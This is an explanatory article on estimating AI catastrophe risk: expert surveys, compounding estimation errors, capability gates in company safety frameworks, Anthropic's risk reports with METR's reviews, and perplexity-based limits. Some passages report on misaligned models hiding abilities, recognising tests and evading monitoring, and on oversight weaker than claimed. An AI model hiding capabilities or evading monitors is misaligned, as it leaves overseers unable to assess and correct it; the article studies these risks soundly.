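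The researchers also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as one might expect of people who all have the same information. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. Some experts therefore seem to have had little sense of when their guesses were far from the group's. But the group's average isn't necessarily correct, so an expert with a low correlation may still have been right.

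Other answers suggest that the task was confusing. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was a third of their estimate for a world without it. Another gave the same estimate for every capability level.

Recruiting people for the other eight scenarios would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five security experts with different backgrounds. On the extortion scenario, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human estimates of the total increase in risk were higher than the model's, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

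A tenfold gap in estimates of AI risk can come from much smaller differences in the inputs, because the formula multiplies three quantities. If the human figure for each is 2.2 times the simulated one, the totals differ by 2.2 × 2.2 × 2.2, a factor of more than ten.

### How errors multiply

Errors multiply too. If experts overstate each of five steps by a factor of 2, they overstate the product by 2⁵, or 32. The order of the scenarios may stay the same, but only if the errors affect every scenario equally. In the invented scenarios below, experts estimate every step to be twice as likely as it is.

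| Scenario | True chance per step | True chance of success | Stated chance per step | Stated chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, five steps | 20% | 0.032% | 40% | 1.0% |
| B, five steps | 10% | 0.001% | 20% | 0.032% |
| C, three steps | 10% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.8% |

A and B stay in the right order, and A remains 32 times as likely as B. But C, which is actually the most likely of the three, drops below A because it has fewer steps with inflated probabilities. SaferAI's scenarios also differ in how many steps they contain, so a shared tendency to exaggerate could put them in the wrong order.

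Errors in random directions tend to distort the product less. If each of the five estimates is equally likely to be twice or half the truth, the product is off by a factor of 2 in about 62% of cases, by 8 in 31% and by 32 in 6%. But an expert who is alarmed about AI in general will probably err in the same direction every time. SaferAI's simulation preserves this bias because it takes all the values in each draw from one expert.

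This lets high estimates strongly influence the average. Suppose one expert's estimates for all five steps are twice too high and another's are half what they should be. Their products are then 32 times too high and 32 times too low, and the average of the two is about 16 times too high. In the extortion scenario, the average of the human experts' simulated results was higher than at least three quarters of those results.

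Ignoring the links between steps can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. If five steps each have a 50% chance of success and are independent, all five succeed about 3% of the time. But if the same skill determines success at every step, an attacker who passes the first step passes the rest, and the chance is 50%. SaferAI asks experts for the chance of each step given success at the one before, which solves the problem only if they adjust their answers to that condition.

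Even the shape of an expert's range can change the result. For quantities, the method uses a distribution whose average is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

Suppose the estimate without AI is most likely 10, with limits of 5 and 100, which gives an average of about 24. If an expert then says that AI would raise the most likely value to 12, but gives limits of 8 and 16, the average falls to 12. The calculated risk is halved even though the expert thinks AI makes things worse.

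In the models, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases to the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers and gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less risk from an AI system that could solve a harder task, although they had been told that it could solve all the easier ones too.

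Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but think the numbers can help with "relative and directional analysis", such as deciding which risks to tackle first. This use is reasonable when the scenarios are similar and the differences are large. But the ranking also needs checking, because the two estimated decreases may be in the wrong direction and simulated experts supplied the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios.

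### What 272 experts thought of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), over the next five years. They did this once assuming no further measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. These five risks had the highest average severity without further measures, with 95% intervals in brackets.

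| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, no further measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

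"Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe without further measures. With pragmatic measures, five were still above 10%: three of the risks in the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

The order of the top five risks is uncertain, because only 0.05 points separate first from fifth and the intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap heavily. When the experts assumed pragmatic measures, the estimated chances of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralization fell by about two-fifths. Those three risks kept their order, but competitive dynamics dropped below environmental harm and unemployment. Such changes in order aren't errors, since measures should reduce some risks more than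 others.

Comparing the same experts' answers from one round to the next would better test whether ranks are steadier than probabilities. Saeri and colleagues report the final ratings but not how they changed between rounds. Small changes would be weak evidence of stability, because the survey filled in each expert's previous answers and keeping them took no effort.

The order also depended on who was answering and how. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, whether or not they had rated those risks, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. Overreliance on AI came 8th, though it ranked only 20th for severity. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, so the severity ranking combines answers from different groups. Of these experts, 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 120 in dangerous capabilities. As with the specialists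 in the extinction tournament, experts in some fields may simply give higher numbers than experts in others.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The probabilities are harder to interpret than the ranks. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or "global democratic collapse", among other things. A reader who sees a 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks may think of a million deaths, but some of the experts may have been thinking of financial losses. Cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year by some estimates, so another $100 billion would be much less surprising than a million deaths.

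Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold for "catastrophic" harm at $10 billion, but raised it after test participants pointed out that some harms already exceeded that. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion is too large to be "severe" and too small to be "catastrophic".

The form of the question may also have pushed the numbers up. An expert with no opinion who split the 100 points evenly among the five boxes would give catastrophe 20%. The panel didn't split its points evenly, since that would give every risk an average severity of 3.0. But the format doesn't encourage answers as low as one in 10,000, and the panel gave even the lowest-rated of the 24 risks a 5% chance of catastrophe with pragmatic measures in place. The survey of the American public about extinction suggests that a different format might have produced far lower figures.

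Nobody asked the experts for the overall chance of a catastrophe, which would have been a useful check on their separate estimates. It isn't clear that they would accept what those estimates imply together. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The panel's estimates don't necessarily imply a chance that high, because the risks are not independent and several overlap.

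Saeri and colleagues state in a footnote that their percentages summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Yet they also conclude that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable under many official risk management frameworks, and comparing a figure with a fixed limit only works if the figure is roughly right. Their conclusion may hold despite a large error. If 21% is ten times too high, the real chance is still about 2%, which most people would find alarming if the outcome were a million deaths, though less so if it were a financial loss.

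As an outside check, the study reports that its figures agree with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, a range wide enough to include both 2% and 20%.

### The case for numbers and the case against

Supporters of numerical estimates argue that without them, people still guess at the risk but don't say so. A government that restricts AI systems once they pass a certain test has already judged that passing it makes them too dangerous, even if nobody has written down how dangerous. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), also at SaferAI, argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that scenarios without estimates aren't enough for weighing trade-offs. An official choosing between two safety measures needs to know roughly how much harm each would prevent.

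Numbers also make it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may not notice that they disagree. If they fill in SaferAI's formula, they may find that they differ only on the number of attackers, and can look for evidence about that. When new evidence arrives, others can update a single estimate without redoing the rest. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage that never comes, its developers will know something is wrong with it, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm fits almost any outcome.

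This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because it needs good data on outcomes. Victims often keep attacks quiet, criminals don't publish their failures, and published estimates of the damage vary widely. AI systems, attackers and defences are also changing at the same time, so a rise in damage may have little to do with AI. Murray and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They propose publishing predictions before experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI, which would test at least some of the pieces.

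Critics worry that people will believe the numbers in the meantime. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes many of the difficulties. Several of its authors work at SaferAI, so the criticism comes partly from people who build such models. Participants doubted that adding detail to a model is worthwhile when the data are poor. A model with dozens of carefully estimated steps looks more accurate than a rough guess, but its result may depend heavily on a few figures that nobody has good reason to believe.

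The paper concludes that AI-simulated experts can give coherent estimates that point in a plausible direction, but that nobody has yet shown these estimates to be accurate in absolute terms. Comparing them with human experts doesn't settle whether they are accurate, because groups of human experts also disagree with one another. Checking for coherence can still catch mistakes, such as risk estimates that fall as the imagined AI becomes more capable. But an expert who overstates every probability by the same factor would pass this kind of check.

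Jackson and colleagues see more promise in comparing several models built on different assumptions. Two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage but rank three safety measures in the same order. They consider such agreement a good sign, and think it may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. This is persuasive for choosing among measures that cost about the same, but a ranking doesn't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Agreement is also less reassuring if the models share data, experts or authors.

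### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Both projects give equal weight to all experts' answers to a question. The risk analyst Roger Cooke devised an alternative that other fields have used for hazards such as volcanic eruptions. Experts answer the real questions along with "seed" questions from their field, whose answers the researchers know but the experts don't. For each question, the experts give three values: one they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one they think it is equally likely to be above or below, and one they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

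These three values divide the possible answers into four bands. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth should land in them about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Cooke measures the departure from this pattern with

D = 2n × Σ s ln(s / p),

where n is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers that landed in a band and p is the share that should have. The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by bad luck. Here are two invented experts who have each answered ten seed questions.

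| | True answers in each band | D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| Expert 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The second expert's ranges were much too narrow, since six of the ten answers fell outside them. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't score well just by giving very wide ones. The second score varies much less than the calibration score, so the first expert would get nearly all the weight. Experts who score below a chosen cut-off get no weight.

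Neither SaferAI nor Saeri and colleagues weighted their experts this way. SaferAI did give its experts simple calibration exercises and had experienced forecasters question their reasoning, but its simulation picks each expert equally often. SaferAI also ran a small test on a security specialist who was reviewing 12 of its probabilities. It had falsified three of them, and the specialist objected to all three. About ten seed questions would extend this kind of check to every expert, and would add little work for people who already make 50 estimates twice.

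Giving more weight to the best experts can't remove an error that all of them share. If they all overstate risks by a factor of 2, the weighted estimate will too, though the researchers should be able to detect this from the seed questions. They could then correct everyone's answers, which would be recalibration instead of weighting.

Finding suitable seed questions for AI is harder. Panels can ask about plenty of recent facts, such as ransom payments or the test scores of new AI systems, but questions about AI catastrophes have no known answers. An expert who does well on the factual questions may be no better than anyone else at judging the risk of catastrophe. In the extinction tournament, experts and superforecasters did about equally well on near-term questions but still disagreed about extinction. Seed questions like those would have given the two groups similar weights, which would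 not have resolved the disagreement.

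## Risk thresholds and capability gates at AI companies

An expert can give the chance of an AI catastrophe as a wide range, but a company with a finished model has to either release it or hold it back. The company can decide by comparing the estimated risk with a risk threshold, a stated level of probability and severity of harm above which an activity is unacceptable. American aviation rules, for example, set a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

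AI companies mostly rely on capability gates instead of risk thresholds. A capability gate bars a company from developing or releasing a model with a given ability until it has put certain safeguards in place. Testers can check whether a model can break into a simulated network, but nobody can yet measure how much damage it will help criminals do.

### Turning a risk into a test

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using risk thresholds to decide where to set capability gates. A company or regulator would first state how much risk is acceptable. It would then build a risk model, like those SaferAI later produced, to find the capabilities at which the risk would exceed that limit unless the company added safeguards.

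Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator will accept one extra biological attack killing over 1,000 people per century, or 0.01 a year. The risk model might say that

extra attacks per year = attempts per year × rise in each attempt's chance of success.

If five groups try each year, each group's chance of success may rise by at most 0.01 / 5, or 0.2 percentage points. The company works out what capability a model would need to help a group that much, and sets the gate at that capability. Testers then only have to check whether each new model has it.

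Setting a capability gate still requires an estimate of absolute risk. If a company assumes that five groups will try to cause harm each year but 50 actually try, the gate should be where the model raises each group's chance of success by only 0.02 percentage points. Testing the model won't reveal this mistake, so a company can honestly pass a gate that is set in the wrong place.

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for writing down an acceptable risk anyway. Abilities have no common unit, so a company that sets its gates without estimating risk may permit far more harm from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Measuring both risks in deaths or dollars lets the company hold them to the same limit. In 2024 companies also seemed to consider mainly whether an ability could cause large-scale harm rather than how likely that harm was, which can make gates too strict. Stating the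 limit in advance also prevents a company from deciding, once it has an attractive model, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

That last advantage is smaller than it looks, because a company that can't move its limit has more reason to lower its risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack. They worry most that the estimates are unreliable, partly because companies know what their models can do but know less than governments about the attackers. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions about gates and releases but not to determine them. Capability tests are more reliable than risk estimates, but they don't measure risk itself.

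Since then, capability gates have spread much further than risk thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, found capability thresholds in 9 of 12 published safety policies in December 2025 (cited in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). California and New York now require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, defined as those that contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. That definition sets a severity but no probability, and a risk threshold needs both.

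### What the rules compare

Anterola and colleagues compare the wording of frameworks from Anthropic (April 2026), Google DeepMind (September 2025) and OpenAI (April 2025). Most of the rules describe a difference from some reference point, though some describe a level of ability.

| Rule | What triggers it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyberattacks ("High") | The model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful weaknesses | Nothing |
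| OpenAI, biological and chemical threats ("High") | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, AI research | A new generation of model takes a fifth of the time, for several months | Progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | The model helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
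| Google DeepMind, AI research | Progress accelerates substantially | Historical rates |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds | No baseline named |
| Anthropic, AI research | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | The rate expected without much help from AI |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also combines absolute and relative judgments of risk. Companies that sign it must define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and leave a safety margin for errors in their assessments. The code requires less of them for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one whose risks they have already accepted.

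Rules that compare a model with its baseline still require people to estimate how much more dangerous the model is, whether the threshold is "significantly" or "substantially" more dangerous or a factor of two or five. People are much worse at this than at judging which of two things is more dangerous, the ability that makes comparison look like the better choice. In one study, students who mostly knew which of two causes of death was more common were typically wrong about the ratio by a factor of more than 20.

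Anthropic has had difficulty with the wording of its own thresholds. Anterola and colleagues quote its April 2026 account of Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company said it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower weapons threshold. Anthropic also acknowledged that, if the upper threshold is read literally, "many models already" give significant help with novel weapons, but it considered that reading a poor guide to the risk it had in mind. In February 2026 it dropped its unfinished category for cyberattacks, and between February and August it updated the novel weapons threshold and the one for AI research.

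The harm from a given percentage increase in risk also depends on how large the risk already is. Koessler and colleagues point out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks, and they want companies to state added risk in absolute terms. But this requires estimating the existing risk, which a purely relative rule was meant to avoid.

### Ten small steps

A rule that compares each model with the last one has a further weakness. Suppose a company may release a model if it is no more than 25% riskier than its predecessor, and each release is 20% riskier. After n releases,

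risk = starting risk × 1.2ⁿ.

| Release | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the starting model | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1st | 20% riskier | 1.2 times | 1.2 in 10,000 |
| 5th | 20% riskier | 2.5 times | 2.5 in 10,000 |
| 9th | 20% riskier | 5.2 times | 5.2 in 10,000 |
| 10th | 20% riskier | 6.2 times | 6.2 in 10,000 |

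All ten releases pass, although the last is about 6.2 times as risky as the starting model. A fixed limit of 5 in 10,000 would have stopped the ninth. The overseers ranked every model correctly and got each ratio right, but the rule failed because it resets the baseline after every release. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview in 134 days, and at that pace ten releases would take only about 22 months.

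Real overseers would probably not notice a 20% increase. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 1% of tests and its successor does so in 1.2%. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, a company would need about 43,000 tests of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If every release raised the rate by another 20%, the tenth release after the first model would behave dangerously in 6.2% of tests, and the company would need only about 200 tests of each to tell those two apart. A company that reports "no significant increase" ten times in a row may therefore have run too few tests to detect each increase. It could detect the accumulated change with far fewer tests by comparing the newest model with the first.

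Multiplying the ten estimated steps together is a poor substitute for that test, because a small bias compounds with each step. If each model is 20% riskier than the last but overseers judge it to be only 8% riskier, they will conclude after ten steps that risk has a little more than doubled when it has risen sixfold.

OpenAI avoids the reset by using 2021 and 2024 as fixed baselines. But a fixed baseline gets harder to use as it ages, because testers have to recreate or imagine what a novice could have done with the tools of 2021. It also yields only a ratio, and a sixfold increase could mean a rise from one in a billion to six in a billion or from 1% to 6%.

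Other companies can also move the baseline. Koessler and colleagues ask whether the existing risk should include risk from AI systems that competitors have released or are about to release. If it does, each company can behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Two companies could take turns slightly exceeding each other's level of risk, and each could truthfully say it had added little.

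A limit on total risk would prevent this, and rocket launches offer a precedent. American regulators used to apply a limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and the blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is about the same overall. A limit for each AI model, with no limit on the number of models, allows the total risk to grow as models are added.

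### One floor for several companies

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that every company would share and outsiders could check. For AI research, they combine the companies' rules into a single threshold, which a model crosses if progress is at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

They calculate the three months by comparing how far ahead of trend each company's rule would let progress get. Let r be normal progress in a year. Anthropic's rule is double the normal speed, which they assume lasts a year, so it adds (2r − r) × 1 = r. OpenAI's is five times the normal speed for m months, which adds (5r − r) × m/12 = rm/3. The two are equal when m is 3.

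The trend has to come from a fixed period, such as 2018 to 2024. If progress speeds up by 50% every year, it passes five times the original rate in the fourth year, though it is always only 1.5 times as fast as the year before.

They test the rule on Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on a composite index of capability. Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145, so progress ran at 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the trend of 16.4. This ratio depends heavily on the model used as the starting point. It is 3.3 when measured from Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, and about 1.3 when measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 138 in February 2025. All three ratios are below the rule's threshold of five, but only the first two exceed Anthropic's factor of two.

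A minimum standard that suits all three companies is also bound to be low. A company could double its speed and keep it there for ten years without breaking the harmonized rule, although by the same reasoning, after one year it would match the lead over the trend that OpenAI permits. For this reason, Anterola and colleagues present the rule as a minimum and would let companies adopt stricter ones.

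For cyberattacks, the proposed gate is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model crosses the lowest threshold if it completes the whole attack even once within a set computing budget. No model had done so before 2026. In April, GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" under its framework and introduced extra safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was more capable but triggered nothing in the company's policy, because the policy no longer had a threshold for cyberattacks.

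Whether a model ever completes a task is an absolute test that is easy to audit and requires no estimate of the probability of harm. But the result depends partly on chance. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. To keep one lucky run from deciding the result, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the type of interval they chose, however, a single success is enough to meet that requirement.

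Using a formula like SaferAI's and inputs they mostly chose themselves, they also estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion in harm a year. They compare this with the $1 billion figure in the state laws, although the laws refer to a single incident and most of the $68 billion comes from many small crimes. The estimate assumes that existing cybercrime causes $500 billion in harm a year, but that figure could be as low as $100 billion, which would cut the added harm to about $14 billion. If AI also helped defenders prevent three quarters of the harm from the most common attacks, about $6 billion would remain.

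All of these figures are well above $1 billion. But for access restricted to vetted customers, the estimate is above or below $1 billion depending on the inputs, and Anterola and colleagues make no firm claim about it.

They propose no working gate for biological weapons because sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is no data to check a risk model against. The closest thing to a full test is Anthropic's trials of how much better people plan attacks with an AI model's help. Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just under the preset warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, so noise could explain both the differences between models and Opus 4.5's result falling below the warning level.

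### What "low" meant

Anthropic also publishes an overall judgment, in words, of the risk from its models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR assessed this first attempt in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

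Readers can tell from the change in rating which way the risk moved, but not how far. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims, most of them graded in words. For instance, it rates severe, unnoticed misalignment across all of a model's behaviour as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes these to mean 1 in 1,000 and 80% would put the chance of misalignment that the safeguards don't contain at 1 in 5,000, while one who takes them to mean 1 in 20 and 60% would put it at 1 in 50.

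METR's best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that Anthropic's August rating was right and the risk as of July 2026 was low. METR agreed mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

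They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In its own list of limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that models may be better at hiding abilities than it believes, may realize more often that they are being tested, and may change suddenly as they grow.

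A rating of "low" is weak evidence if the method would probably return "low" whether or not the risk is low. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is higher than low. If Anthropic's methods would return "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is higher, the August rating should reduce that 20% only to about 17%.

The review was, in its own words, "relatively lightweight", and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The reviewers' reason for agreeing was the model's limited ability. That reason matters more than the agreement because it won't carry over to the next model, as better safeguards might. Nobody can therefore accept the next model on the grounds that it resembles this one.

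A company can also misjudge past risk. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

METR's reviews of the risk from automated research show how hard it is to assess risk close to a cut-off. In May METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 but said that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR noted from its own earlier research that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. More objective evidence was also running out, because by August models scored so near the top of the best task-based tests that the tests could no longer rank them.

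Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was plausibly above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. If an estimate of 1.97 has a typical error of 0.3, which seems optimistic, there is a 46% chance that the true value is over 2 and the public statement was wrong.

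METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily judge for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

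### A precise number that measures something else

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure with almost no room for interpretation. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that companies should compare models by how well they predict text. If p is the probability a model gives to the word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next, then

loss = −average of ln p, and perplexity = e^loss.

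A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal in which companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI systems do.

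The measure has advantages. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it is a good candidate for one such metric, and quotes a METR employee who considers it better than counting computing power because companies keep learning to get more from the same computers.

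Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's loss figures but objected to relying on them. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples, and Lorica adds that o3's loss was about the same as GPT-4o's.

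| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A threshold based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Perplexity, which is calculated from loss, can be measured precisely, but it puts these models in the wrong order of capability. The doctors' estimates and the mock jurors' awards were often in a sensible order, but on the wrong scale.

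Kaplan also objects that companies could easily make the loss figure worse without making the model weaker. And if a limit applies only to the first stage of training, Kaplan expects companies to put more effort into the second, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

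Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Open-weight models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models did (95% interval, 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, especially once a cap left companies with no other way to improve.

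These objections concern capability, which is only a stand-in for risk. Nobody has shown how likely harm is at any given perplexity, so a perplexity limit would be exact but arbitrary. It could still help to slow everyone down by the same amount while monitoring catches up, because using a common scale matters more for that purpose than having the correct one.

### Numbers or margins

Supporters of numerical limits can point to the ten releases, which only an absolute limit or a comparison with a fixed starting point would have stopped. Of the two, only the absolute limit accounts for whether the starting point was safe. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries very rarely set qualitative risk thresholds such as "proceed only if the risk is low".

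However, the yearly probability those regulators accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Some of this variation may be reasonable, since a useful or unavoidable activity can justify more risk. But it means AI companies can't simply borrow a figure, and a company that wanted a lenient threshold could find a respectable precedent.

The alternative is to describe the danger in words, test for it, and leave a margin for error. Companies already do this when they act before they are sure. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" for biological threats without definitive evidence that it met that threshold, and Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower weapons threshold. Engineers similarly use backup systems and designs that fail safely, which help even if nobody knows the probability of failure. A threshold described in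 words also gives a company less reason to produce an artificially low risk estimate, although the company can still argue about what "significantly" means.

Comparisons between models can help a company decide how large the margin between alarm and danger should be. Mythos Preview scored 9 points higher than the model before it. If the alarm went off at 155 points and danger began at 160, a company could have gone from 152 to 161 in one release, passing both thresholds at once. The margin should therefore be larger than the biggest jump the company expects between models, which it can judge from its own past releases without estimating probabilities. Deciding where danger begins, however, requires a judgment of absolute risk.

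A company can also use rough risk estimates if it adds a safety margin. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and estimates may be ten times too low, the company can stop at an estimate of 1 in 100,000, though it will sometimes hold back a model that was safe enough. Choosing the margin requires knowing roughly how wrong the estimates can be, and nobody knows that for AI catastrophes. The American public's two estimates of the chance of extinction differed by a factor of 750,000, and a company that allowed for an error that large could never release a model.

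## Nuclear plant errors: turning paired comparisons into probabilities

Nuclear engineers also had to estimate risks with little data. A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely a plant is to have a serious accident by multiplying probabilities along chains of events, some of which are human mistakes, such as picking the wrong switch. Operators' mistakes had contributed to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so analysts wanted a probability for each kind of error, but they rarely had one. Seaver and Stillwell (1983) explain in *Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities* that experiments at working plants would have been extremely expensive, if they were possible at all, and that simulators produced data slowly. Swain and Guttmann had extrapolated most of the figures in their standard handbook from loosely related tasks or supplied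 them from their own judgment.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore paid for research into whether people who knew the plants could supply the numbers. Seaver and Stillwell thought the record of weather forecasters and doctors was encouraging, but they warned that people overestimate events with severe consequences and that many ways of asking for probabilities work badly when those probabilities are tiny. In one of the methods they recommended testing, experts say only which of two errors is more likely, and a statistician turns their choices into probabilities.

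### From choices to a scale

The method uses a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. When an expert thinks about an error, it produces an impression of how likely the error is. The impression varies from one occasion or expert to another, following a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The expert picks whichever error gives the stronger impression at that moment. If all the impressions vary equally, then

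P(A judged likelier than B) = Φ(s_A − s_B),

where s is an error's average impression and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. The Bradley–Terry model does the same job with a slightly different curve.

Comer, Seaver and colleagues (1984), in *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment*, give step-by-step instructions, with an example in which 20 experts compare six tasks:

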